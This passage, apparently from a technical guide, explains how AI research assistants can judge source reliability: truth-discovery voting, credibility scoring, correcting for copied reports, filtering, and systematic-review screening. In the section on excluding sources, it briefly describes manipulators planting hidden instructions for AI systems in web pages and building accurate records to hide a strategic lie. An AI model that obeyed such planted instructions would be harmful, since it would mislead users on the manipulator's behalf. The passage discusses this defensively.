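The remaining method needs no rater and goes back to research on *truth discovery*, the problem of working out which source is right when databases or websites conflict. TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu introduced in 2007, assumed that a website is trustworthy if it states many true facts, and that a fact is probably true if trustworthy websites state it. Each estimate depends on the other, so the program started with a guess and updated the two in turn until they stopped changing. Knowledge-Based Trust, a 2015 method from researchers at Google, applied a similar idea to facts that software had extracted from web pages. It estimated the software's misreadings separately so that they wouldn't count against a website.

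Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, adapted the approach to language models. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means having a model answer from documents that a search has fetched. In their version, Reliability-Aware RAG, the model first answers a set of test questions from each source's documents separately. It answers "I don't know" when a source has nothing relevant, and a filter substitutes the same words when the documents don't support the model's answer. Another program groups answers that mean the same thing. The procedure then runs as follows:

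1. Give every source *i* the same weight, vᵢ = 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights of the sources behind each answer, and choose the answer with the largest total.
3. Estimate each source's reliability as its accuracy against the vote: wᵢ = (number of source *i*'s answers that match the vote) / (number of questions source *i* answered).
4. Turn that estimate into a new weight: vᵢ = L × wᵢ − 1, where L is the number of possible answers.
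5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the weights stop changing.

Step 4 gives zero weight to a source that does no better than guessing. On a yes-or-no question L is 2, so a source that matches the vote half the time gets 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. A source that matches it less often gets a negative weight, so its "no" counts as slight evidence for "yes". For open questions, where the number of possible answers is unclear, Hwang and colleagues set L to the number of sources, since each could give a different answer.

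Suppose five sources answer four yes-or-no questions, and the right answer is always "yes". A and B are right on all four. C is right only on the first question, D only on the second and E only on the third.

| Source | Right on questions | Matches with first vote | New weight | Matches with second vote | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.5 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.5 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
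| C | 1 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 1 of 4 | −0.5 |
| D | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 1 of 4 | −0.5 |
| E | 3 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 1 of 4 | −0.5 |

In the first vote, "yes" wins the first three questions by three to two, and "no" wins question four by the same margin. A and B therefore match the vote on three questions. Each of C, D and E matches it on two, the one question it got right and question four, which all three got wrong. In the second vote, "yes" wins question four by 1 to 0. The reliabilities are then 100% for A and B and 25% for the others, which are their true records, and further rounds don't change them. Without the rescaling in step 4, the weights would be 0.75 for A and B and 0.5 for the others, and the second vote on question four would be tied at 1.5 each.

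If C, D and E copy one another's wrong answers and all say "no" to every question, "no" wins each time by three to two. C, D and E match the vote on all four questions and get a weight of 1, while A and B never match it and get −1. The next vote gives the same result, so the weights stop changing. The three copies keep full weight, and a "yes" from either honest source counts as evidence against "yes". The press release and the four news articles in the supplement example could have the same effect.

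Checking one answer by hand could prevent this if the assistant sets the starting weights from that question alone. A and B then start at 1 and the copies at −1, and every vote gives the right answer. Correcting that one answer and voting on the other three questions as before is not enough, because the copies still match three of the four answers and continue to decide the votes. The other remedy is to detect the copying and correct for it.

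Hwang and colleagues tested the procedure on sources they made from standard question sets. In one test, nine sources were each right either 90% or 10% of the time, and each had documents on about 60% of the questions. The model, Llama 3 8B, answered questions people had typed into Google.

| Unreliable sources among nine | Accuracy with equal votes | Accuracy with estimated reliability | Accuracy with true reliability |
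|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 7 | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

Voting could identify two honest sources among seven dishonest ones because the dishonest sources picked from nine wrong answers at random and so seldom agreed with each other. The honest sources agreed whenever both had the answer. The researchers generated every source independently, so they never tested copying. These conditions are close to ideal for the method, and a network of websites repeating one false story would be a much harder test.

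In another test, the filter raised accuracy from 49.0% to 53.7%. Four unreliable sources had documents on only a tenth of the questions, and the model often filled the gaps from its own knowledge or invented an answer. Some of these answers were right, which gave the sources credit they hadn't earned.

To avoid querying every source for every question, which takes many model calls, Hwang and colleagues start with the most reliable source, work down the list, and stop after finding four that have something relevant. With 1,000 sources, this cut model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Accuracy fell to 68.9% when they took the four most reliable sources whether or not those had anything relevant.

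They also tried the method on real claims by two politicians and posts by one breaking-news account on X. For each claim, the model searched Google News and judged whether it was true.

| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Share that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 104 | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| Account on X | 244 | 66.0% | 73.8% |

The estimates are fairly close, but the politicians' claims came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, so journalists had already investigated all of them. Some of the method's success may come from finding their verdicts. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialized topics remain difficult because there are fewer references to compare. Their estimates also need periodic updates, and would be dangerously out of date if someone hacked a reliable account.

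### Estimating credibility from a single set of documents

Reliability-Aware RAG needs many test questions before it can estimate a source's reliability. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the credibility of individual documents from a single search, without hand-labelled examples. It borrows from *weak supervision*, a way of labelling data that uses the agreement between several imperfect labellers to work out which are more accurate. In CrEst, each retrieved document acts as a labeller.

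Like many retrieval systems, CrEst turns documents into lists of numbers, but it measures the squared distance δ between every pair of documents. It imagines an unseen "true" document and calls each real document's expected squared distance from it e. If documents depart from the truth independently, the distance between two of them is the sum of their errors, so δ₁₂ = e₁ + e₂. Three documents give three such equations, which together yield the error of the first:

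e₁ = ½(δ₁₂ + δ₁₃ − δ₂₃)

The credibility score is 1/e₁, so a document scores highly when it lies close to the others. The assistant can label each document's credibility as low, medium or high for the model. If it has access to the model's internals, it can instead directly increase the model's attention to higher-scoring documents.

Suppose a search returns the press release about the supplement, one news article rewriting it, and the registered trial. The squared distance between the press release and the article is 2, and each is at a squared distance of 10 from the trial. The estimated error is then ½(2 + 10 − 10) = 1 for both the press release and the article, and ½(10 + 10 − 2) = 9 for the trial. The trial therefore gets a ninth of the credibility of a press release based on a retracted study. This happens because the method assumes that the sources' errors are independent, but the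 article inherited the press release's errors.

Adila and colleagues recognize that CrEst can fail when more than half the documents are unreliable. They consider this rare and cite a 2016 study of search results, but the study predates language models that made it easy to fill the web with similar pages. In their tests, CrEst usually improved answers. Labelling documents by credibility raised the accuracy of one small model, Mistral 7B, from 59.7% to 64.3% on questions from Google users. On another question set, it lowered Gemma 7B's accuracy from 26.6% to 22.6%. Many of the unhelpful documents in these tests lacked the answer, so part of the gain may come from recognizing relevance rather than credibility. Closeness in meaning is also a crude guide to agreement, since "lowers blood pressure" and "does not lower blood pressure" share nearly all their words.

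### New sources and unfamiliar subjects

When a website is too new to have a rating, a reputation or a history of agreement with other sites, an assistant can still check its articles. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, built a system that works without the website's name. It searches for evidence on each article, classes the article as true, mixed or false, and checks for bias, propaganda and misleading headlines. Recent articles count more: one published n years before the site's newest article has a weight of 1/(n + 1). If a site's two articles from 2026 are true and its three from 2024 are false, the true ones have a total weight of 2 and the false ones 3 × ⅓ = 1. The site's record is then two-thirds true by weight, compared with two-fifths by a simple count.

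Using only the checks for truth, the system placed 95% of 300 websites at the factual-accuracy level that Media Bias/Fact Check had given them, compared with 90% when old and new articles counted equally. The researchers also tried a method from *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, which asks a language model the questions that professional fact-checkers would ask about an outlet. It reached 85%, and most of its errors were on the 30 sites that had appeared after the models' release, probably because it relied heavily on what the model had learned in training. Checking articles avoids that problem but requires many articles, and the 300 sites had an average of 84 each. Sites that pose as local newspapers can also publish many harmless articles for the system to check.

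When a source has only a short record, the assistant can combine it with the average for similar sources:

estimated reliability = (k × m + c) / (k + n)

Here *m* is the average reliability of similar sources, *c* is how many of the source's *n* checked claims were right, and *k* is how many checked claims the average counts as. If similar sources are right 70% of the time and *k* is 10, a new source starts at 70%. After five correct claims out of five, it rises to (7 + 5)/15, or 80%, whereas a simple count would give 100%. The hard part is deciding which sources are similar. Classifying them by type, as *NewsBench* does, is a reasonable start.

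The same formula helps when a source's reliability varies by subject. Suppose a newspaper is right on 95% of political claims but only 60% of medical ones, and 90% of its checked claims are political. Its overall record is 91.5%, which is far too high for a question about a supplement. Keeping a separate record for each subject solves this but leaves fewer claims in each. An assistant that has checked 200 claims across ten subjects has about 20 per subject, and a source that is right 80% of the time could easily score 70% or 90% on 20 claims. The assistant can use the newspaper's overall record as *m* and its medical claims as *c* and *n*. With *k* still at 10, six correct medical claims out of ten give an estimate of about 76%, which will move towards 60% as the assistant checks more medical claims.

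## Combining sources that disagree or repeat one another

Knowing that a newspaper is right about 76% of the time on medicine may not be enough for an assistant to decide what to answer when the newspaper contradicts a trial report. Before weighing the two sources, the assistant has to work out what kind of disagreement this is, because sometimes both are right.

### Kinds of disagreement

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, divided sets of search results into five types and described the right response to each.

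| Type | Example question | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without hedging |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the answers, without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Describe the debate neutrally |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Give the latest answer |
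| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the wrong source |

The researchers distinguish complementary answers from a real dispute by asking whether one person could accept all the answers at once. If one page reports that the supplement lowers blood pressure in people with hypertension and another reports no effect in healthy adults, both can be right, and the user's question was too vague. A news article published before the older trial was retracted is outdated rather than dishonest.

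Expert annotators labelled 458 questions, each with about nine Google results. Models usually found the right facts but often handled the disagreement badly. On questions with a single right answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its thinking mode included that answer 91% of the time. But it gave the right kind of response to only 68% of all the questions, and to 36% of those on which opinion or research was divided, where it tended to give only one side or lean heavily towards it. Asking the model to name the type of conflict first raised that last figure from 36% to 73%, and telling it the correct type raised it to 88%.

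Models still often get the type of conflict wrong. The best model in 2025 identified it correctly for 65% of the questions. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports 70% for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash on 406 of those questions. Removing every publication date barely changed the results, even for outdated information, apparently because models look for phrases such as "former" or "as of". A model that relies on such phrases would not recognize page 3 in the supplement example as outdated, since the wording of a press release doesn't change when a journal retracts the trial.

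Only five of the 458 questions involved misinformation, so Khatri and colleagues took 96 questions on which the sources had agreed and planted a false answer in one page for each. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognized misinformation in 52% of these cases and wrongly reported it in 3% of the unaltered ones. It is unclear how much a model gains from naming the type of disagreement before it answers. The improvement was 3.7 percentage points by one AI judge's scores and not significant by another's.

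Real searches can mix several of these problems. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAMDocs, a benchmark of 500 ambiguous questions, such as when Michael Jordan was born. A basketball player of that name was born in 1963 and a professor in 1956. One to three documents support each right answer, and the researchers added up to two documents with false answers and up to two irrelevant ones. A response counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and no false one.

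Llama 3.3 70B scored 32.6% when it read all the documents together. The researchers' own method scored 34.4%, the best in the study. It gives each document to a separate copy of the model, has the copies debate for up to three rounds, and then summarizes the result. When a question had two right answers, one supported by a single document and the other by up to three, ordinary prompting did up to 8% worse because the model tended to drop the answer with less support. Adding up to three false documents reduced its score by 46%. The models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better, but an assistant still needs a principle for deciding how much three documents should count against one.

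### The odds rule for yes-or-no claims

When a claim is simply true or false, the principle comes from Bayes' theorem. It is easiest to state in odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A source of reliability *r* says "yes" with probability *r* if the claim is true and 1 − *r* if it is false. Its "yes" therefore changes the odds as follows:

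new odds = old odds × r/(1 − r)

A "yes" from a source that is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 2.3, and a "no" divides them by 2.3. For a source that is right 90% of the time, the factor is 9. A source that is right half the time doesn't change the odds. When a question has *n* possible wrong answers, *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) multiplies this factor by *n*, because two sources are less likely to give the same answer by chance.

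The rule requires the sources' errors to be independent of one another. Suppose the assistant starts from even odds, takes the press release and the four news articles to be 70% reliable each, and takes the registered trial to be 90% reliable. If it counts the five reports as independent, the odds that the supplement works are (7/3)⁵ × 1/9, or about 7.7, which is a probability of 88%. But the articles only rewrote the press release, so the assistant should count the five as one report. The odds are then 7/3 × 1/9, or about 0.26, which is a probability of 21%. Once the assistant notices that the journal has retracted the trial behind the press release, it can drop that report as well, and the probability falls to 10%.

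Counting copies as independent also magnifies the effect of any mistake in *r*. If the reports were 60% reliable instead of 70%, the probability would fall from 88% to 46% with five reports counted, but only from 21% to 14% with one.

Reports are often neither copies nor fully independent. One of the four reporters might have telephoned a heart specialist, for example. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for measurements with normally distributed errors, in which *k* sources whose errors have correlation ρ are worth this many independent ones:

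k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here is roughly what it implies for the supplement, with five reports at 70% and one trial at 90%.

| Correlation between the reports' errors | Independent reports they are worth | Probability that the supplement works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 31% |
| 1 | 1 | 21% |

The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no claims. In simulated cases, Shao and colleagues calculated that three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 were worth 1.7 independent ones, whereas the formula gives 1.9. But even a modest correlation matters a lot. In the supplement example, a correlation above about 0.23 makes it more likely than not that the supplement doesn't work.

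A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this on four models in cases where two sources made three reports each and the prompt stated how dependent the reports were. When the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, which made their probabilities less accurate because it discarded useful evidence. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction hurt when the errors were independent and helped when the reports were exact copies.

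Failing to discount reports that share an origin can be much worse. In experiments with a real agent in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a method that treated every report as independent gave ranges that contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% with 32 reports that shared an origin. The problem disappeared when the reports had separate origins.

*Split the Labor* (2026) describes a compromise: group sources that depend on one another and discount the evidence that accumulates within each group. The paper also counts a well-informed source's silence about a claim as evidence against it. For example, a detailed review of the supplement's effects that never mentioned blood pressure would slightly lower the odds that the supplement affects it.

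### How shared errors reveal copying

The assistant has to find copies before it can discount them, and agreement alone is poor evidence of copying. Two careful bookshops will list the same author for a book because both are right, but they are unlikely to list the same wrong author independently. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) expresses this as a formula, in which ε is how often an independent source is wrong, *n* is the number of possible wrong answers, and *c* is the chance that a copier copied any given item. Each item that two sources both list multiplies the odds that one copied the other. The last two columns use ε = 0.2 and *c* = 0.8, which the researchers later used in a test on bookshops.

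| What the two sources do | Multiply the odds of copying by | With 100 possible wrong answers | With 1 possible wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same right answer | (1 − ε + cε)/(1 − ε) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Give the same wrong answer | cn/ε + 1 − c | 400 | 4.2 |
| Give different answers | 1 − c | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When a question has 100 possible wrong answers, one shared error is as strong a sign of copying as 33 shared correct answers. On a yes-or-no question, a shared error is much weaker evidence, because any two sources that are wrong must give the same answer. An assistant should therefore compare details that sources could get wrong in many ways, such as the dose or the number of participants. If a press release gives a trial 212 participants instead of 221, and four news articles also give 212, the reporters almost certainly didn't read the trial report.

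Detecting copying and identifying wrong answers depend on each other, so Dong and colleagues update the two estimates in turn, much as TruthFinder does. They then count only the part of a copier's vote that is probably its own, because a copier may have checked some items or added others. If a source has a 90% chance of being a copier, and copiers copy 80% of their items, its vote counts as 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.28.

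Accuracy can also suggest which source copied the other. According to *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), a source has probably copied part of its data if the items it shares with another source are much more or much less accurate than the rest of its data.

Dong and colleagues tested the approach on 877 online bookshops that listed authors for 1,263 computer science books, and checked the results for 100 books against their covers. Majority voting gave the right authors for 71% of these. Weighting shops by accuracy raised this to 79%, correcting for copying raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. A vote among only the ten shops that others seemed to copy most was right for just 58% of the books, so being copied often was no sign of quality.

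*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that looking for shared errors doesn't reveal copying when the copied source makes few errors. Undetected copying does less harm in this case because the copies are mostly right, but it can still make an assistant overconfident. The method also needs many items to compare, and a single question about a supplement may not provide enough.

### What an assistant can check during a search

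Wording is the easiest thing to compare. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for shared five-word sequences and linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because many near-copies were missing from the sample. Among 150 of the linked pairs, 52 were news agency stories, 40 were articles shared between outlets with the same owner, and 22 were licensed content from elsewhere. Another 27 were false matches on standard text, such as login pages.

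Matching words is a much less useful way to find copies now that a publisher can have an AI model rewrite an article in seconds. The detector caught 92% of reprints that the researchers had edited as a newspaper might, but none of 600 rewrites by three language models. Most of the models tested in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gave exact repetitions less weight, but a reworded copy lacks that obvious cue.

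An assistant can instead check whether a later article names any people, places or organizations that the earlier one didn't. This check separated AI rewrites from independent reports of the same event almost perfectly, but it identified only 17% of real articles that shared a source with an earlier one, perhaps because reporters may add a name or two without checking the main claim.

When one article has copied another, dates help show which came first, because an article can't have copied one that appeared later. But two articles from the same morning may both come from a press release that the assistant hasn't found, so it should also trace each claim to the source the article cites for it. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which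 had passed an automatic check for correctness. In 33.2% of them, Yuanbao cited several web addresses that all traced back to the same evidence.

In medical research, a trial's registration number is an especially useful way to tell whether sources share an origin. One trial can produce many papers, and the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, advises reviewers to link all the reports of a study while keeping what is useful in each. If pages 1 and 2 in the supplement example had the same registration number, they would be describing the same trial.

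A model that can recognize a shared origin may still ignore it when weighing evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 evidence from one trial of a migraine drug, then asked which of two further papers came from a different trial. It chose correctly in all ten runs. When they asked it in separate runs to weigh the evidence, it counted a second paper from the original trial as independent corroboration in all five. The same happened with an asthma drug and a kidney drug. In two later sets of trials, telling the model to combine evidence by study reduced this error from four runs in five to none. An assistant should therefore group documents by origin before weighing them.

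Grouping copies can also protect a model from repeated lies. Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into real articles and showed the model phi4 only one report from each group of detected copies. It accepted 9% of the copied lies, down from between 57% and 67% without grouping. The share was 14% when AI had rewritten the copies and 34% when the rewrites also contained invented details. Outlets that coordinate on a lie without copying one another remain an unsolved problem.

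### Reranking by a reliability prior

A developer can also use reliability earlier, when the assistant decides which documents to read. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the query by a *prior*, a number set in advance for its type of source:

score = similarity × prior

The priors were chosen by hand: 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organizations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated content, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. If the seller's blog has a similarity of 0.9 and the registered trial 0.6, multiplying by the priors gives the blog 0.45 and the trial 0.57, so the trial moves ahead.

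The researchers tried this on 120 health documents and ten queries. The average share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. They defined relevance by topic, not source, so the gain may only mean that the more reputable documents in this small collection were more often on topic. The method did little against ten misleading documents that the researchers wrote to resemble the queries. These documents' average share of the top five fell from 32% to 28%, and their share rose for two of the ten queries.

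Even this small reduction depended on recognizing bad sources by type, which was possible because the misleading documents were correctly labeled as AI-generated or user-generated. Misleading documents with more respectable labels were harder to keep out. The formula would also give the retracted trial the full 0.95. Because it scores each document separately, the four news articles would each keep their 0.75 and could take four of the top five places. It would work better if the assistant first grouped copies and checked for retractions.

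### When to report a disagreement

Some disagreements have no right answer. Whether a small fall in blood pressure is worth taking a capsule every day depends on what the user values, so the assistant should describe the main views. The odds rule doesn't apply here, however many people hold each view.

For a factual question, the assistant can repeat the calculation with other plausible values for how reliable the sources are and how much they depend on one another. If the answer stays much the same, the assistant should give it. The five favourable reports on the supplement outweigh the trial only if their errors are nearly independent, but the assistant can see that four of them are rewrites of the fifth. Describing this as a debate between five reports and one trial would mislead the user.

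If reasonable changes reverse the answer, the assistant should report the disagreement. Two independent trials that are each 90% reliable and reach opposite results leave the odds where they started, so choosing one would be guessing. How much certainty is enough also depends on the decision. A 10% chance that the supplement works is a good reason not to buy it, but the assistant should mention even a 10% chance that it interacts dangerously with the user's medication.

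Saying only that "sources disagree" doesn't help the user much. Zhao and colleagues expect an answer to attribute each position to its sources, then weigh those sources' authority, recency and consistency. If two sound trials disagreed, the assistant might say that one found a benefit in people with hypertension over six months, the other found none in healthy adults over six weeks, and neither studied people already taking medication for hypertension.

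## When to discount a source and when to exclude it

An assistant that applied the odds rule perfectly would never need to exclude a source. A source that is right half the time multiplies the odds by 1, so including it has the same effect as removing it, and a source that does slightly better than chance adds a little information. Because the assistant could ignore any report that didn't help, more reports couldn't make its answers worse on average.

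Suppose an assistant starts from even odds on a yes-or-no claim. It has one source that is right 90% of the time and three weaker ones that are each right 70% of the time, and all four err independently. If all three weak sources contradict the strong one, they outweigh it, because together they multiply the odds of their answer by (7/3)³, or about 12.7, while the strong source multiplies the odds of its answer by only 9. Two weak sources are not enough. The assistant should therefore follow the strong source unless all three others disagree with it, which makes the assistant right with probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.3³) + 0.1 × 0.7³, or 91%. The table compares this with two cruder methods and shows what happens if the weak sources are no better than chance.

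| What the assistant does | How often it is right if the weak sources are 70% reliable | How often it is right if they are really 50% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs the weak sources at 70% | 91% | 80% |
| Excludes the weak sources | 90% | 90% |
| Counts all four equally and tosses a coin for ties | 85% | 65% |

Excluding the weak sources loses one percentage point when the assistant's weights are right, but gains ten when the assistant has badly overrated those sources. The argument against exclusion is sound only for accurate weights, which few assistants have.

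### Reasons to exclude anyway

In principle, uncertainty about a source's reliability is a reason to discount it further rather than exclude it. Suppose the three weak sources are equally likely to be all 70% reliable or all 50% reliable. Then they have a 23.4% chance of all being right and a 7.6% chance of all being wrong. If they all contradict the strong source, they divide the odds by about 3 instead of 12.7, which lowers the assistant's confidence from 90% to 75% but doesn't change its answer. This calculation requires some idea of how far off the reliability estimates could be. When an assistant has none, it can exclude the weak sources to limit the error they can cause, and it loses little by doing so if better sources cover the same claim.

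Even a perfect reasoner would have to leave pages out if it couldn't read them all. An assistant that can open only 20 pages out of 1,000 should choose the ones likely to add the most information. A fourth rewrite of a press release adds almost nothing, even in an excellent newspaper, while a mediocre forum may have the only account of a side effect. Skipping a page for this reason doesn't mean the page is unreliable, and it shouldn't count against the publisher on the next question.

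Deliberate manipulation is a stronger reason to exclude a source, because a manipulator can choose when to lie. A supplement seller could publish 499 accurate articles about vitamins and one false one about its own product. Its record would be 99.8% accurate, so the odds rule would multiply the odds that the false claim is true by 499. The assistant could judge the seller only on claims that affect its sales, but it may have no record of those. A manipulator can also hide instructions for AI systems in a page, such as to recommend its product. Discounting the page's claims doesn't help if the model follows the instruction. The assistant has to remove the instruction or keep the page away from the model.

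Models also weigh evidence badly, even when they have the facts they need. GPT-5.5 could identify two papers as coming from the same trial but still counted them as separate evidence. Developers can avoid relying on the model's weighing by removing the second paper before the model reads it.

### What a filter removes

Suppose a filter screens 1,000 pages, 100 of which are unreliable, and removes 90 of the unreliable pages and 45 of the 900 good ones. The 45 include 20 of the 100 good pages from small or local outlets.

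| Pages | Before | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Good, from small or local outlets | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Good, from other outlets | 800 | 25 | 775 |
| Total | 1,000 | 135 | 865 |

The filter cuts the share of unreliable pages from 10% to about 1%, but 45 of the 135 pages it removes are good. It removes two unreliable pages for every good one, so it is worth using if relying on an unreliable page does more than half as much harm as losing a good one.

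That balance depends on how common unreliable pages are. If only 20 of the 1,000 were unreliable, the same filter would remove 18 of them and 49 good pages, so nearly three-quarters of what it removed would be good. A less accurate filter could also remove mostly good pages. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of reliable news outlets in the comparison with NewsGuard, and at that rate a filter would remove 288 of the original 900 good pages.

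The filter removes 20% of the good pages from the small outlets and about 3% of those from the others. A developer who looked only at the overall rate of 5% would miss this difference. A national story usually appears on many pages, so an assistant can still cover it if the filter removes one. But a local newspaper may be the only source on a town's contaminated well, and if the filter removes its page, the assistant has no source on the well.

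A developer can also filter with a fixed list. A *blocklist* excludes the sources on it and admits the rest, while an *allowlist* admits only the sources on it. They differ in how they treat sources that nobody has assessed, which make up most of the web. Experts had rated only about 0.14% of the popular sites in the ranking that Yang and Menczer used. An allowlist built from those ratings would exclude nearly every forum, company page and specialist's website, whatever its quality. A blocklist built from them would admit nearly everything, including new sites that manipulators register to replace blocked ones.

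An allowlist is best for questions that a known set of sources can answer completely, such as whether a regulator has approved a drug. A blocklist suits publishers with a documented history of deliberate deception, since their good record on other subjects may be part of the deception. The assistant should discount a merely mediocre publisher rather than use either list to exclude it. Publishers change owners and habits, so each entry on a list needs a reason and a review date.

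### How systematic reviewers screen studies

Medical researchers have long had to decide which of thousands of search results to exclude. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) describes how a team conducting a systematic review first writes a protocol, then searches databases, screens every record against fixed criteria, extracts data from the studies that qualify, assesses their quality and combines their results. The exclusion criteria mostly concern what a study examined and how, for example whether it was a randomized trial in adults. The team assesses quality later, among the studies it has kept, so it can give a weak trial less weight instead of excluding it.

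Reviewers measure screening by *recall*, the share of relevant studies they keep, and *precision*, the share of kept studies that are relevant. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* explains that reviewers generally put recall first because they consider losing a relevant study worse than reading an irrelevant one. They can still reject an irrelevant study when they read its full text, but nobody looks again at a study that was dropped because of its abstract.

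Cochrane, an international network that produces such reviews, adopted a program to recognize randomized trials. Thomas, McDonald and colleagues (2021) report in *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies* that Cochrane's search specialists required at least 99% recall, however little work that saved. The developers chose the program's cutoff using 49,025 older records, of which 1,587 reported trials. Reaching 99% recall on these records meant accepting 8% precision, which implies that the program still discarded roughly 60% of them. The developers then ran the program on 44,007 records of studies that Cochrane reviews had included. It missed 224 of these (0.5%), and it missed older records more often than recent ones.

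The program doesn't assess records whose abstracts have fewer than 400 characters. Cochrane's volunteers read them instead, so they aren't discarded just because they have too little text. A later comparison, *Combining search filters for randomized controlled trials with the Cochrane RCT Classifier*, suggests checking database labels as well. The program missed four trials because their titles and abstracts didn't mention the study design, but database staff had already labelled three of them as randomized trials.

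A reviewer who screens abstracts alone has about a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, according to an estimate that Flemyng and colleagues (2025) cite in a joint position statement for Cochrane and three partner organizations. They suggest using AI as a second reviewer to reduce that risk.

Language models have screened studies well when the criteria are precise. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, a 2025 test on a review of treatments for loss of pleasure, GPT-4o kept every study that the reviewers finally included. It kept 58% to 100% of the records that people had passed at the abstract stage, but people pass many records that they later reject. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested three older models on five reviews in 2026. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept at least 90% of the eligible studies in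 every review, while Qwen 2.5 kept between 77% and 89%. In *Every record or rank and stop*, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 kept 100% of the eligible studies in four Cochrane reviews with 1,268 records. It decided on every record and logged a reason each time. The usual alternative is to rank the records and stop partway down, which misses any relevant study ranked below that point.

Broader questions are harder to screen for. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) had people and models screen 1,131 records for research on what people's gaze means to others. Keywords could mislead, since an irrelevant study might mention eye tracking and a relevant one might not use the expected words. A lead reviewer, a team of four assistants and two separate runs of GPT-5.4 each kept a little under half the records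 and found 82% to 83% of the 316 studies that proved eligible. Gemini 3.1 found 84%, but kept 57% of the records. True recall may be lower for all of them, because nobody checked the records that the lead reviewer, the team and the models guiding the review had all rejected.

The two GPT-5.4 runs used the same instructions and records but disagreed on 94 records, including 29 eligible studies that only one run kept. Keeping every record that either run kept would have raised recall to about 87%, but would have left about 47 more records to read than a single run. Figalová and colleagues conclude that language models are better suited to supervised screening than to excluding records on their own. Most questions that users ask a research assistant are closer to this loosely defined review than to a search for randomized trials of one drug, so the weaker results are probably the better guide.

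Cochrane has also been testing AI tools in its own review updates, in a study called CESAR. According to Gartlehner in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, the researchers will drop a screening tool if its measured recall is below 80%, or if the top of the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates that fit the results reasonably well) is below 95%. They would keep a tool that finds 45 of 50 relevant studies, since its true recall could still exceed 95%. They would drop one that finds 450 of 500, because its measured recall is also 90% but the larger sample rules out a true recall above 95%. They also run each fully automated task ten times in one day, which should expose the inconsistency that Figalová and colleagues found.

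Until such results settle the matter, Flemyng and colleagues allow reviewers to use AI if the reviewers can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour, and hold them responsible for the result. Their organizations support a set of recommendations called RAISE, for Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis. Nested Knowledge, which sells a screening tool, reports in its summary *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* that under RAISE reviewers should validate AI screening within each review. The excerpts that Cochrane published in 2026 address AI agents that, like research assistants, write and run their own searches. Reviewers may use such agents to get a sense of the literature, but not for formal evidence retrieval.

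An assistant that answers in ten minutes can't screen sources the way a Cochrane team does, but it can follow the same order. It can start by dropping only irrelevant pages, keep doubtful ones until it has read them, and judge quality last.

### Retracted papers

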